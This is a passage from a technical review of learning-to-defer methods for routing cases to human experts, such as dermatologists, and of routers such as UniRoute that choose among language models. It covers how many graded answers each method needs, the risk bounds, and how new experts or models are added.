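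None of these experiments used a deferral system with practising clinicians. A convincing test of transfer would train the system on staff from some hospitals and then have it choose cases for staff at others. The mammography comparison partly fits this design, because readers from two regions judged the same images, but it has far too few examinations to train a rejector, describe each new reader and test the result on the remaining cases.

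## How many recorded decisions are needed?

Experts spend time answering cases at two stages. People in the training population have to answer enough cases for the system to learn when to defer, and each newcomer then has to answer enough to show what they are good at. A hospital collects the training answers only once, but it needs a new set of answers from every hire.

### Answers for training

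In the blood-cell experiment in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, L2D-Pop used every training expert's answers to all 11,959 training cases. The profile method used only the context sets, which had 15 cases from each of eight classes, or 120 per expert. At 30 seconds per image, answering the cases would take each expert about 100 hours for L2D-Pop and one hour for the profile method.

The experiment used the larger figure, but L2D-Pop could be trained on fewer decisions. Its loss sums terms for only the experts who answered each case, so a hospital could give each expert a tenth of the images and leave out the missing terms. The comparison doesn't show how much this would reduce accuracy.

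Context-only training still requires true labels for all 11,959 images. It also loses any information about differences within a class that L2D-Pop's extra answers could provide.

If training requires fewer answers from each expert, the best use of the saved effort may be to recruit more experts. Six experts who answered every blood-cell image would supply 71,754 answers. If a hospital network could find almost 600 experts, it could collect 120 answers from each for the same effort and learn far more about how skill varies.

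Another way to reduce the number of recorded decisions is to choose which questions to ask experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) weighs the cost of querying an expert during training against how much the answer would improve the deferral system. It argues that bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward, suit this problem poorly because a query's cost is immediate but its benefit comes later, through a better system.

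### Answers for a newcomer

The methods differ much less in how many recorded decisions they need from a new expert. L2D-Pop's context sets had 50 to 140 cases in the 2024 experiments, about the same as the profile method's 120. Whether that is enough depends on what the rule has to estimate about the expert.

The profile method has to find the class on which the expert is most accurate. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* gives a number of cases per class that is guaranteed to be enough. Let Δ be the gap between the expert's accuracy on their best class and on their second-best. If every recorded accuracy is within Δ/2 of the true one, the best class must also have the best record. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that a share based on n answers misses by Δ/2 or more to 2exp(−nΔ²/2). With K classes, the chance that at least one of them misses is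 at most K times that. Setting this equal to an acceptable error rate δ and solving for n gives

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

For a simulated specialist, who is right outside their speciality with the overlap probability p and otherwise guesses, the gap is

$$\Delta=(1-p)\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

For seven classes and 95% confidence, an overlap of 0.2 gives a gap of 0.69 and requires 24 cases per class. An overlap of 0.8 gives a gap of 0.17 and requires 384 cases per class. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap four times smaller requires 16 times as many cases. A dermatologist would need more than 22 hours to get through 384 cases in each of the seven classes. The experiments used 15 cases per class.

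Hoeffding's inequality can give a number far higher than needed because it has to hold for every possible accuracy, including those near 50%, where records vary most. The simulated specialists are much easier to identify because their record on their speciality is always perfect, so the system can pick the wrong class only if the specialist also gets every case right in some other class. With 15 cases per class, that almost never happens at an overlap of 0.2. At an overlap of 0.8, it happens in at least one of the six other classes about 31% of the time, and a system that broke ties at random would pick the wrong class about 16% of the time. For 95% confidence with these specialists, 4 cases per class would be enough at an overlap of 0.2, instead of 24, and 22 would be enough at 0.8, instead of 384.

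Real experts probably have less obvious specialities. If an expert is right on 90% of cases in one class and 80% in each of the other six, the true best class would rank first only about 41% of the time with 15 cases per class. The bound requires 1,127 cases per class. The success of 15 cases in the simulations is therefore little guide to how many a clinic would need to find a doctor's best class.

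A rule that estimates an expert's chance of being right on a case only has to get right whether that chance is higher or lower than the classifier's. The closer the two chances are, the more data this takes, but the less a mistake lowers accuracy. In the earlier example, a lesion is 62% likely to be melanoma, and dermatologist A has a 74% chance of being right on it and dermatologist B 60%. If the system estimates these chances by adding up each dermatologist's recorded accuracies, weighted by the class probabilities, then with 15 cases per class it would correctly defer to A about 97% of the time. It would correctly keep the case from B only about 59% of the time, but deferring to B lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points.

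All these figures assume that the hospital chooses the cases by class. If a type of lesion makes up 1% of cases, a newcomer would have to read about 1,500 consecutive cases to see 15 lesions of that type. The hospital can avoid this by drawing the warm-up set from already diagnosed cases.

### Asking experts about themselves

A newcomer could also say what they are good at. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* proposes using this self-assessment to set the prior, Beta(u, v), for each class in the competence profile.

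If a dermatologist reports being right on 90% of melanomas, the system might start from Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 0.9, instead of the neutral Beta(1, 1). A neutral profile would become Beta(9, 1) after the dermatologist read eight melanomas correctly. The sum u + v sets how much weight the claim gets. Beta(90, 10) has the same mean, but it takes ten times as much evidence to move it.

A wrong claim therefore costs extra cases. With true accuracy a and n recorded answers, the expected estimate is

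$$\frac{u+na}{u+v+n}$$

Suppose the dermatologist who claimed 90% is really right on 40% of melanomas. The expected estimate would fall below one half only after more than 40 recorded melanomas with a Beta(9, 1) prior, or more than 400 with a Beta(90, 10) prior. With a neutral prior, the expected estimate starts at one half and falls with each recorded melanoma.

The method's lower confidence bound gives little protection here, because a confident prior also narrows the uncertainty. Under Beta(9, 1), the bound at one standard deviation is already 0.81 before the dermatologist has read any images. With a modest expert, the system will instead keep cases that it should have deferred.

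In an experiment on HAM10000, Strong and colleagues found that an accurate prior helped as much as about 50 context cases, or roughly seven per class. That is a useful reduction, nearly half of a context set with 15 cases per class. But the experts were simulated, the researchers knew their true accuracies, and nobody rated themselves. The experiment therefore measures how much a correct self-assessment helps, but not how often doctors' self-assessments are correct. A cautious hospital could give a doctor's self-assessment the weight of a few cases, so that the recorded answers quickly outweigh it if they disagree.

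### Generating the missing training answers

Ramgolam and colleagues keep L2D-Pop but replace most of its training answers with generated ones. They start with a data set in which every image has a true label but each expert has answered only a few. The method then works as follows:

1. A large image network learns to classify the images from the true labels. Its weights then stay fixed, and it serves only to turn images into features.
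2. A second model takes an expert's context set, with two cases per class, and a new image. Using attention, it predicts whether this expert would label the image correctly. One model serves all the experts, so what it learns from one can help with another.
3. The second model trains on the answers that the experts really gave. It also trains on images they haven't answered. For each of these, it makes a prediction from a lightly altered copy. If it is at least 95% sure, it treats the prediction as true and learns to repeat it on a heavily distorted copy.
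4. The trained model fills in an answer for every expert on every image. If it predicts that the expert would be right, it writes down the true label. Otherwise, it picks one of the wrong labels at random.
5. L2D-Pop trains on the completed table as if the experts had supplied it.

Picking the wrong label at random doesn't affect the deferral term in L2D-Pop's loss, which depends only on whether the expert was right. But it removes any pattern in an expert's mistakes, such as a tendency to label melanomas as harmless moles.

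On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Ramgolam and colleagues used about 100 real answers per expert and came close to the accuracy of the same system trained on complete answers. They report that 50 per expert already closed most of the gap. On traffic signs, 86 answers per expert, or two per class, were enough for the attention version to match the fully labelled system's expert accuracy on deferred cases, at 95.0%.

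These simulated experts were about as easy to imitate as experts can be, though, because a single answer per class reveals whether they are always right or always wrong on it. By contrast, an expert who is right on 70% of a class would get both of two cases right only 49% of the time, and would get one right and one wrong 42% of the time. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a "clean" starting set, in which an expert is consistently right or wrong on each type of image, and that noise in that set can do disproportionate damage. They contrast their method with a probabilistic one by Nguyen and colleagues, which handles noisy answers but uses more data.

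Even a perfect model of an expert could produce misleading answers at the fourth step, which turns a probability into a yes or no. Suppose a dermatologist is right on 70% of a group of similar-looking lesions and the model estimates this correctly. Since 70% is more than half, the model generates a correct answer for every lesion, and L2D-Pop learns from a record of 100% accuracy. If the classifier is right on 75% of these lesions, the system learns to defer them and loses five percentage points of accuracy on them. An expert who is right on 45% would get a record of 0% accuracy, and the system would learn to keep cases even where its classifier is right only 35% of the time. Drawing each answer at random, using the estimated probability that the expert is right, would avoid this error. The simulated experts couldn't reveal the problem because their accuracy on every class was already 0%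 or 100%.

The model can also reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly predicts with 95% confidence that an expert reads dark-skin melanomas well, it trains on that prediction and then adds a correct answer from that expert to the table for every such image. The deferral system can't detect that thousands of these answers were generated from a hundred real ones. A hospital could check for this error by holding back some real answers from each expert and comparing them with the generated ones, ideally for each subgroup of patients.

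### Deferring without training on the experts

Bary and colleagues' conformal system uses an ordinary classifier, a table of each expert's past answers and a rule for combining them, so it does not require training a rejector.

The rule begins with conformal prediction, which needs a calibration set of labelled cases that the classifier didn't train on. In the simplest form of conformal prediction, the system looks up the probability that the classifier gave to each calibration case's true label. It then sets a cutoff so that only a chosen share α of these probabilities fall below it. For a new case, it lists every label whose probability reaches the cutoff. As long as new cases resemble the calibration cases, the list contains the true label at least 1 − α of the time. That guarantee is an average over all cases, so the list can miss the true label more often for a rare tumour than for a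 common mole.

If the list has one label, the system gives that answer. With a cutoff of 0.2, the classifier would label a lesion that is 97% likely to be melanoma. The lesion with probabilities of 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10 would have two labels on its list, melanoma and harmless mole, so the system would defer it.

To choose the expert, the system keeps only those of each expert's past answers where both the answer and the true label are on the list. The share of these that are correct is the expert's *segregativity*, and the system gives the case to the expert with the highest segregativity. For this lesion, someone who rarely confuses melanomas with moles should get the case, even if they are poor at everything else.

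The definition has a weakness when experts can give any answer. Suppose dermatologist E has assessed 20 melanomas and 20 moles. E identified every mole and 8 of the melanomas, but called the other 12 melanomas "something else". That answer is not on the list, so the calculation drops those 12 cases and E scores 28 out of 28. Dermatologist F, who got 18 of each right and confused the rest with each other, scores 36 out of 40. The system picks E, who misses most melanomas. Some earlier conformal systems require the expert to choose from the list, which would prevent E from answering "something else", though E might then guess.

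Bary and colleagues compared the system with several methods that train on a fixed pool of experts. The table gives their results with one of three classifiers, next to the most accurate of those trained methods, the design by Verma and colleagues with a pre-trained classifier:

| | CIFAR-10H: trained rule | CIFAR-10H: conformal rule | HAM10000: trained rule | HAM10000: conformal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
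| Answers from each expert | 50,000 | 1,500 | 8,000 | 840 |
| System accuracy | 99.62% | 99.22% | 89.15% | 89.58% |
| Share of cases deferred | 100% | 49% | 15% | 39% |

On HAM10000, the conformal system needs far fewer answers in advance than the trained method, but 240 more consultations per 1,000 patients afterwards. This is partly because the trained method kept improving its classifier, which then needed less help. With nine experts, the conformal system needs 64,440 fewer answers in advance, and the extra consultations would equal that number after about 270,000 patients.

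To test whether the trained rule needs all 50,000 answers, Bary and colleagues retrained it on CIFAR-10H with between 2,000 and 50,000 answers per expert. They estimate that it needed between 11,407 and 17,678 to reliably beat the conformal system, which used 1,500. When the classifier also had to be trained from scratch, the range was 17,196 to 25,879. Their headline saving of 91.3% matches a comparison with 17,196, the low end of that range. Compared with 11,407, the low end for the stronger, pre-trained version, the saving is about 87%.

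Learned rules compare poorly in this result partly because the generated training answers depended only on an image's class, so a trained rule could not learn that someone struggles with particular images. Bary and colleagues acknowledge that their conformal rule assumes a person is equally skilled on all images in a class. They also compared it only with fixed-pool methods, so the 11,407 answers are the number needed to retrain such a method for a new team. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the conformal rule beats L2D-Pop or competence profiles.

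A newcomer can join this system at once because each expert's segregativity depends only on that person's answers. The hospital adds the newcomer's table of answers, and the classifier, the cutoff and everyone else's scores stay the same. To remove someone, the hospital deletes their table. A newcomer's table is smaller than the totals above because 700 of each expert's answers were used to choose α and the way of scoring labels. That leaves 140 answers on HAM10000, about 70 minutes' work, and 800 on CIFAR-10H.

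Bary and colleagues chose those sizes by increasing the number of cases per class until accuracy stopped improving. On HAM10000, this took about 10 per class, and they used 20 to be safe. On CIFAR-10H, it took about 80. The difference makes sense because the simulated skin experts ranged from 14% to 80% accuracy, while the average CIFAR-10H annotator was right about 95% of the time. Someone that accurate makes only about four mistakes in 80 pictures, so a short test shows little about which mistakes they tend to make.

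Adding the newcomer changes who receives the deferred cases, but not which cases the system defers. That still depends on α, which the hospital tuned for the old team. If the newcomer is much better than their colleagues, the classifier will keep answering some cases it should now defer, until the hospital retunes α with answers from the new team.

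## How can a new AI model be added from its answers to test prompts?

Choosing which language model should answer a prompt is much like choosing which dermatologist should read a lesion. Commercial routers already make this choice between models. OpenAI built one into GPT-5, and Microsoft sells one as a paid service (Xue, Lou and colleagues, 2026, *R2-ROUTER*). Test answers are much faster to collect from a language model than from a dermatologist. A dermatologist who spends 30 seconds on each image needs more than three hours for 400 test cases, while a language model can answer thousands of prompts in an hour. It can also answer the same prompts as every other model, so no answers are missing from the record.

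New AI models appear often. Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, grew from about a million models at the end of 2024 to more than two million a year later, according to *Federate the Router* (Askin, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Prices also vary widely between models, so sending every prompt to the most accurate one wastes money on easy prompts.

*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents UniRoute, a router that can add a new model after the model has answered a few hundred test prompts. UniRoute needs only the answers, so the model's owner doesn't have to reveal its weights.

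### The best choice when every model has a price

Suppose the system's owner wants as few errors as possible for a given average spend. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best router sends prompt x to the model e with the lowest value of

$$1-a(x,e)+\lambda\,c_e$$

where a(x,e) is the model's chance of being right, c_e is its price and λ converts money into errors. The same λ applies to every prompt because the budget limits only the average, so money saved on one prompt can buy accuracy on another. If the choice were between a classifier and one expert at the same price, this would be the earlier deferral rule.

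### Recording where a model fails

The router has to estimate a(x,e) for a model it has only just met. The simpler version of UniRoute does this in four steps:

1. A fixed text-embedding model turns each prompt in a large training set into a list of numbers. Prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. An algorithm called K-means sorts these prompts into K clusters, each around a central point. (K counts clusters here, not labels.)
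3. Each prompt in a much smaller test set, whose correct answers are known, joins the cluster with the nearest centre.
4. The new model answers the test prompts, and the system works out the share it gets wrong in each cluster.

If cluster k contains n_k test prompts, the model's entry for that cluster is

$$\psi_{e,k}=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{b\,\in\,k}\mathbf{1}\{m_b\neq y_b\}$$

These K error rates are the expert representation. When a live prompt arrives, the system finds the nearest cluster and uses each model's error rate there to estimate 1 − a(x,e).

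This is close to a competence profile, with clusters of prompts instead of classes. Nobody knows a lesion's class in advance, so a profile by class needs a classifier's probabilities to be useful, but a prompt's cluster depends only on its text, so the router can look it up directly.

These steps don't use the old models' answers, so this version of UniRoute, unlike L2D-Pop, has no rule learned from earlier experts that could mislead it about a new model. The accuracy of its estimate depends on how well the test prompts represent the live ones, not on whether the new model resembles earlier models.

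### An example with two clusters

Suppose a router has a maths cluster and a facts cluster, with 200 test prompts in each, and chooses between two models. A third then joins the pool:

| Model | Wrong on maths | Wrong on facts | Price per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 15% | $1 |
| Large | 20% | 8% | $10 |
| Newcomer | 24% | 30% | $3 |

The owner will pay up to 10 cents to avoid one wrong answer. At that rate, every dollar in the last column counts as much as one percentage point of error, which gives these scores:

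| Model | Maths | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 61 | **16** |
| Large | 30 | 18 |
| Newcomer | **27** | 33 |

Before the new model was added, the router sent maths to Large and facts to Small. Now it sends maths to the new model. The clusters and the old models' scores are the same as before, and the router has only compared one more number in each column.

If half of the live prompts are maths, the average price falls from $5.50 to $2 per 1,000 prompts, while the error rate rises from 17.5% to 19.5%. This follows the owner's instructions, because using Large for maths now costs 17.5 cents per error avoided, more than the owner chose to pay. But an owner with $5.50 to spend would want a different λ. The best use of the savings is to send seven in nine of the facts prompts to Large, at about 13 cents per error avoided, which brings the error rate down to 16.8% for the original price. So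 a new model can require a new λ even when the router needs no retraining, much as the conformal system's α needs retuning when the team changes.

### Learning which prompts belong together

K-means groups prompts by the similarity of their text, which isn't always what decides whether a model gets them right. A simple multiplication and a hard question about prime numbers may sit side by side. The second version of UniRoute therefore learns a map from prompts to clusters. In place of a single nearest cluster, each prompt gets a set of weights that add up to one:

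$$w_k(x)=\frac{e^{\theta_k\cdot\varphi(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j\cdot\varphi(x)}}$$

Here φ(x) is the prompt's embedding and θ_k is a list of numbers that the system learns for cluster k. The predicted error is the weighted average Σ w_k(x) ψ_{e,k}. Training adjusts the θ's so that these predictions fit the old models' right and wrong answers on the large training set. Adding a new model still requires only its K error rates.

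For example, a question about the number of days between two battles might get a weight of 0.7 for maths and 0.3 for facts. Adding price to the predicted error gives 26.4 for Large, 28.8 for the new model and 47.5 for Small, so the question goes to Large. Under the simpler version, it would have counted as pure maths and gone to the new model.

The learned map depends on the old models. If each of them makes errors as often on algebra as on geometry, their answers don't train the map to separate the two, and it will probably miss the difference for a new model that is good at only one. This is a milder form of the problem with training experts, because the new model's error rates still come from its own answers.

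### What the risk bound measures

A model's skill can vary within a cluster, and the router can then choose badly by relying on the cluster's average. Suppose the newcomer gets 4% of algebra prompts and 44% of geometry prompts wrong, while Large gets 20% of both wrong. Half of the maths prompts are algebra, so the newcomer's average is still 24%, and the router sends it all the maths prompts, for an average score of 27. The best router would send the algebra to the newcomer and the geometry to Large, which would lower the average score by 8.5 points to 18.5.

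Jitkrittum and colleagues put a limit on this loss. In the notation used here, the cluster router's excess over the best router is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_e\;\big|\,(1-a(x,e))-\psi^{*}_{e,k(x)}\,\big|\Big]$$

where k(x) is the prompt's cluster and ψ* is the model's true average error there, as opposed to its average on the test prompts. The quantity between the bars is the gap between a model's error on this prompt and on its cluster as a whole. The bound takes the largest gap of any model in the pool and averages it over prompts. In the example the newcomer's gap is 20 points on every maths prompt, so the bound is 20 points and the real loss is 8.5. If every model were equally good on all the prompts in a cluster, the bound would be zero.

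The first version of *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) states this bound in its main text, but its appendix proves only a bound twice as large. The smaller bound still holds when each prompt belongs to one cluster, because the router then picks the same model for the whole cluster. That model's gaps average out to zero, leaving only the gap for the model the router should have picked. With a learned map, the router's choice can change from prompt to prompt, so the larger bound is safer.

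Neither figure accounts for luck in a small test set. Askin and colleagues give a bound for a similar cluster router that does. It has three parts:

$$2L\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mu(x)\rVert\;+\;2L\,\Delta_{\max}\;+\;2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KM/\delta)}{2\,n_{\min}}}$$

The first part grows with the distance between a prompt's embedding and its cluster's centre μ(x). L measures how quickly a model's value can change between nearby prompts. The second part reflects how much live prompts differ from the ones used to build the router. The third part accounts for sampling error, where M is the number of models, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and n_min is the fewest answers any model has in any cluster. B is 1 when price doesn't matter and larger when it does.

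With 20 clusters, 10 models, 20 answers from each model in each cluster and a 5% chance of failure, the third part alone comes to 95 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 1,800 answers per cluster from every model. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. If a model is wrong on 24% of the prompts in a cluster, the estimate of its error rate there would have a standard error of about 10 points with 20 test prompts and 3 points with 200.

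Using more clusters makes the prompts within each cluster more similar but leaves fewer test prompts per cluster to measure the new model's performance. The exact number seems to matter little in practice, since UniRoute's results changed little with the number of clusters, according to an online summary of *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*.

### The tests with unseen models

The experiments used four public collections of prompts with recorded answers from many models: EmbedLLM (112 models), SPROUT (15), Headlines (12) and RouterBench (11). In each collection, two-thirds of the models were available for training, and the router was tested on choosing among the remaining third. Only EmbedLLM, with about 37 new models, supports the claim of "more than 30 unseen" models, because the other collections had only four or five new models each.

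The results below come from the online summary of *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*. "Cost" is the lowest spend at which the router matches the most accurate new model, as a share of that model's price. "Area" is roughly the router's average accuracy across all spending levels.

| Method | EmbedLLM cost | SPROUT cost | Headlines cost | EmbedLLM area | SPROUT area | Headlines area |
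|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroRouter | 87.5% | 100.0% | 88.0% | .607 | .820 | .819 |
| Nearest neighbours | 45.9% | 29.6% | 43.7% | .636 | .844 | .830 |
| Retrained network | 35.9% | 80.9% | 74.2% | .641 | .829 | .823 |
| Retrained matrix factorisation | 36.6% | 84.2% | 80.9% | .640 | .825 | .821 |
| UniRoute, K-means | 33.7% | 19.6% | 56.9% | .649 | .850 | .828 |
| UniRoute, learned map | 33.1% | 23.4% | 34.9% | .652 | .846 | .832 |

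ZeroRouter uses only each model's price and overall error rate, not the prompt, so it is the same as UniRoute with a single cluster. The nearest-neighbour method averages a model's errors on the test prompts most similar to the incoming prompt. The two retrained methods train from scratch on the new models' answers to the small test set.

On EmbedLLM, both versions of UniRoute matched the best new model for about a third of its price. Retraining did almost as well there but far worse on SPROUT, where the retrained network needed four times the budget of the K-means version. The network probably overfit, since a few hundred answers are enough to estimate some error rates but not to train a network.

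The cost figures exaggerate the differences. On SPROUT, the K-means version's area is only 2.1 points above the retrained network's. When accuracy rises slowly with spending near the top of the curve, closing even a small accuracy gap takes a lot of money. On RouterBench, routing saved almost nothing, because every method had to spend nearly 99% of the best model's price to match it.

The learned map made the most difference on Headlines, where it lowered the cost from 56.9% to 34.9%. This suggests that the old models' records separated the Headlines prompts in ways the prompts' text didn't. The nearest-neighbour method also beat the K-means version on Headlines by both measures.

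That simple method deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because its area is within 1.6 points of the better UniRoute version on all three collections. Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and Gourru (2026), in *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval*, compared it with other routers that can take on new models, using five benchmarks that included EmbedLLM, SPROUT and RouterBench. It matched or outperformed them, and it still worked with as little as 1% of the past data. An owner with a file of graded answers could reasonably start with this method.

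### Adding answer length to the description

UniRoute gives each model one error rate per cluster, as if it always answered at the same length. But models are priced by the token (a word or part of a word), so a short answer from an expensive model can cost less than a long one from a cheap model. In the earlier example, suppose Large gets 10% of facts wrong when told to keep its answers short, at a price of $2 per 1,000 prompts. Its score on facts is then 12, which is better than Small's 16, although Large scored worse than Small with full-length answers.

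Xue and colleagues' R2-Router chooses a model and a length limit together. To handle new models, they combined it with UniRoute, so that each model has an error profile at each of 16 length limits. They began with six models and added five. The combined router had an area of 0.623, against 0.590 for the original UniRoute, and needed 80% less money to match the most accurate model.

This shows that length control still helps after new models join the pool. It is weaker evidence of how accurately either router describes a new model, because the extra choices of length apply to the old models as well. The new model also has to answer each test prompt 16 times, though many of those answers are very short. Fewer length settings may be enough, since six to eight came close to the full result in a separate test of R2-Router without new models.

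Xue and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with those of human experts. Any bias the grader has towards a new model's writing style would affect that model's profile.

### No retraining and light retraining

Several organisations can describe a new model together. Askin and colleagues use federated learning, in which participants build a common system without sharing their raw data. In their cluster router, each organisation keeps its prompts private but reports how many fall in each cluster and how well each model did on them. A server then averages the results, weighted by the number of prompts. If a model is wrong on 20% of one hospital's 30 prompts in a cluster and 40% of another's 10, the shared error rate is 25%.

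One experiment tested this with ten simulated organisations. Three models were withheld during training, and each organisation then ran them on 10% of its prompts. The cluster router only had to compute new averages. A second router, a neural network with a separate output for each model, needed an extra output for each new model. The organisations trained these outputs while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Both routers balanced accuracy and cost better once the new models were added.

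The second approach is light retraining. So is CONCUR, a system by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) that gives each pairing of a model with a prompting style its own two small networks, one to predict accuracy and one to predict cost. The methods compare as follows:

| Router | Work after the newcomer has answered |
|---|---|
| UniRoute, either version | Count its errors in each cluster |
| UniRoute with length limits | Count its errors in each cluster at 16 length settings |
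| Federated, clusters | Average the counts from all organisations |
| Federated, network | Train one new output |
| CONCUR | Train two new networks |
| R2-Router on its own | Train new predictors, about 30 minutes on one graphics card |

All of these methods leave the old models' scores unchanged, so adding a new model can't change the choice between two existing ones, whereas full retraining can. Skipping light retraining saves little time. Xue and colleagues estimate that adding Gemini 3 Pro Preview to R2-Router costs less than $50 in fees, plus the half-hour of training. The stronger argument for counting is that it seems to need fewer answers, judging by the retrained methods' results on SPROUT.

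Chen and colleagues object that UniRoute relies on predefined prompts, which limits how well it adapts to varied tasks. The objection is fair, but it also applies to CONCUR, whose networks learn from a fixed set of tasks that the new model has answered. Avoiding test prompts altogether requires a different kind of router, such as one that uses a written description of the model.

### When live prompts differ from the test prompts

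A cluster router assigns every prompt to the nearest cluster, even if the prompt is unlike anything in the test set. If users begin to ask about legal contracts and the test set contains none, those prompts might be assigned to the facts cluster. The router would then use Small's 15% error rate on facts as its estimate for contracts, even if Small gets half of them wrong. It wouldn't detect the mistake, because it records only how models did on the test prompts, not how they do on live ones. A simple safeguard would be to flag prompts that are far from every cluster centre and send them to the strongest model.

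Askin and colleagues argue that public benchmarks don't represent real use, and their experiment gives some idea of how much a narrow set of prompts weakens a router. Each simulated organisation had its own mix of topics. On everyone's prompts, routers built from a single organisation's data had an average area of 0.655 with clusters and 0.683 with the network, while the shared versions reached 0.747 and 0.750. Part of that gap comes from the smaller amount of data, since each prompt had an answer from only one model. However, when the organisations' topics barely overlapped, the shared network did worse for some organisations than their own network did. A weighted mix of the two generally did at least as well as either.

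Xue and colleagues tested a change in prompts more directly by training R2-Router on science and engineering questions and testing it on other subjects. Its area was 0.71, against 0.67 for the next-best method. The 2025 version of *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* also tests a change in prompts. Neither test included unseen models, although in practice new models and new kinds of prompt often arrive together.

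Test prompts can also become too easy. If two new models get 1% and 2% of a cluster wrong, 200 prompts are too few to tell them apart reliably, and the router will choose mostly by price. That is sensible for prompts as easy as the test prompts, but it could be a bad mistake on harder ones.

### When a model has already seen the test

A new model's training data may include the test prompts and their answers. The 2025 version of *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* suggests that test prompts can come from standard benchmarks, which are convenient but often public. Suppose the new model in the example gets 40% of maths prompts wrong when it hasn't been trained on them, but 40% of the maths test prompts were in its training data and it answers all of those correctly. Its recorded error is then 0.6 × 40%, or 24%, the figure in the table. The router sends it all the maths prompts,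 and the error rate on live maths prompts doubles from Large's 20% to 40%.

Leaks do the most damage when they affect some models more than others. If every model had memorised half of the test prompts, all the recorded error rates would be half their true size. The router would act as if λ were twice as large and favour cheaper models, but an owner who tuned λ to a fixed budget would get the same choices as before. Real leaks are probably less even, because public prompts have been online longer by the time a newer model trains. The new model's error rate is therefore probably the most understated.

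An owner can guard against this by keeping the prompts private, or by writing fresh ones and comparing the new model's error rates on the old and fresh sets. With 200 maths prompts in each set, those rates would be about 24% and 40%, a gap more than three times its standard error. The fresh prompts might be harder, but the owner can check that by running a model that finished training before either set existed. If the older model does equally well on both, the new model's gap probably comes from a leak.

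## Can a router judge a new model from a description or a few examples?

UniRoute needs a few hundred graded answers before it can use a new model. Collecting these takes little effort for short questions, but a lot if each test task takes an AI agent hours or needs a human grader. Description-based routers use a text about the new model instead and need no graded answers. RouteFM, a pretrained router, needs about eight, which it interprets using what it learned from many earlier models.

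### Descriptions in the prompt

*Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) trains a small language model as a router that answers factual questions with help from a pool of six larger models. Its prompt contains the question and a short paragraph about each model. The router reasons about what it needs to know, sends a query to a model of its choice and reads the reply, repeating this up to four times before giving its own answer. Zhang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 14,000 questions, rewarding answers that exactly matched the correct one. They could also penalise the use of expensive models, but set this penalty to zero in their main experiments.

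GPT-4o wrote a paragraph about each model by summarising its model card, the public document in which the developer describes the model. Adding a new model means pasting another paragraph into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues added two this way, Palmyra-Creative-122B and Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, without further training, and the average share of exact matches on four sets of questions rose from 45.8% to 46.3%.

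That is a net gain of 11 questions out of 2,000, with two sets improving and two getting worse. The router samples its output at random, so two runs with the same pool could easily differ by this much. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the router called either new model. In their case studies, the router trained without a cost penalty had learned to call Llama-3.1-70B almost every time. If it kept doing so, its score would have stayed about the same whatever the new paragraphs contained. The paragraph on Palmyra also gives the router little reason to send it trivia questions, since the strengths it lists are storytelling, poetry and marketing copy.

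The test does show that adding the two models did no harm, which isn't guaranteed. In one comparison, an untrained model split each question into parts and assigned each part to a model in the pool. Adding the same two models lowered its score from 30.5% to 25.4%.

The descriptions are weak evidence of a model's ability. Zhang and colleagues say a description can give price, latency and example performance, but the ones they print include none of these and read more like advertising, with phrases such as "cutting-edge" and "setting a new standard". The same six model names also appeared throughout training, so the router could have learned to choose models by name and made little use of the text. This would resemble L2D-Pop's shortcut of tying its rule to particular classes.

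The router in *E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a task among anonymous models, using a profile of each one's capabilities, cost and tools. Adding a third model that it hadn't trained with improved its performance. This is better evidence of transfer than Router-R1's half-point gain, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the profile and how much from having another model to call.

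### Replacing the most used models

Removing the models a router usually picks makes it harder for the router to avoid new ones. *RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a router that calls one model, reads the answer and then either stops or calls another, up to three in total. The router represents each model by an embedding of a one-paragraph description and scores them all with the same network, so the network doesn't need a separate output for a new model.

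They trained the router on one pool and then removed the three models it had used most: GPT-5, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and the non-thinking version of Qwen3-235B took their places. The table compares the unchanged router with one trained on the new pool:

| | Original pool | New pool, unchanged router | New pool, retrained router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported average | 59.32% | 53.97% | 60.61% |
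| Simple average of nine benchmarks | 68.1% | 58.9% | 68.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 90.57% | 66.04% | 86.79% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 23.53% | 21.01% | 35.29% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 88.16% | 85.51% | 88.65% |
| Queries for which it chose a replacement | 0% | 98.18% | 97.59% |

The retrained router is the fairer comparison, because the new pool might be better or worse than the old one. Using descriptions instead of retraining lowered the reported average by 6.6 points. The reported averages don't match the simple means of the nine benchmark scores, probably because they give larger benchmarks more weight. With equal weights, the drop is 9.6 points.

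Huang and colleagues take the 98.18% selection rate as a sign that the router can actively use new models. But the retrained router chose replacements about as often and did much better, so the unchanged router probably often chose the wrong replacement. In a separate test of each model alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 36% and 35% of SWE-bench tasks, and Qwen3-235B solved 17%. The unchanged router solved 21%, which suggests that it sent many of these tasks to Qwen3-235B.

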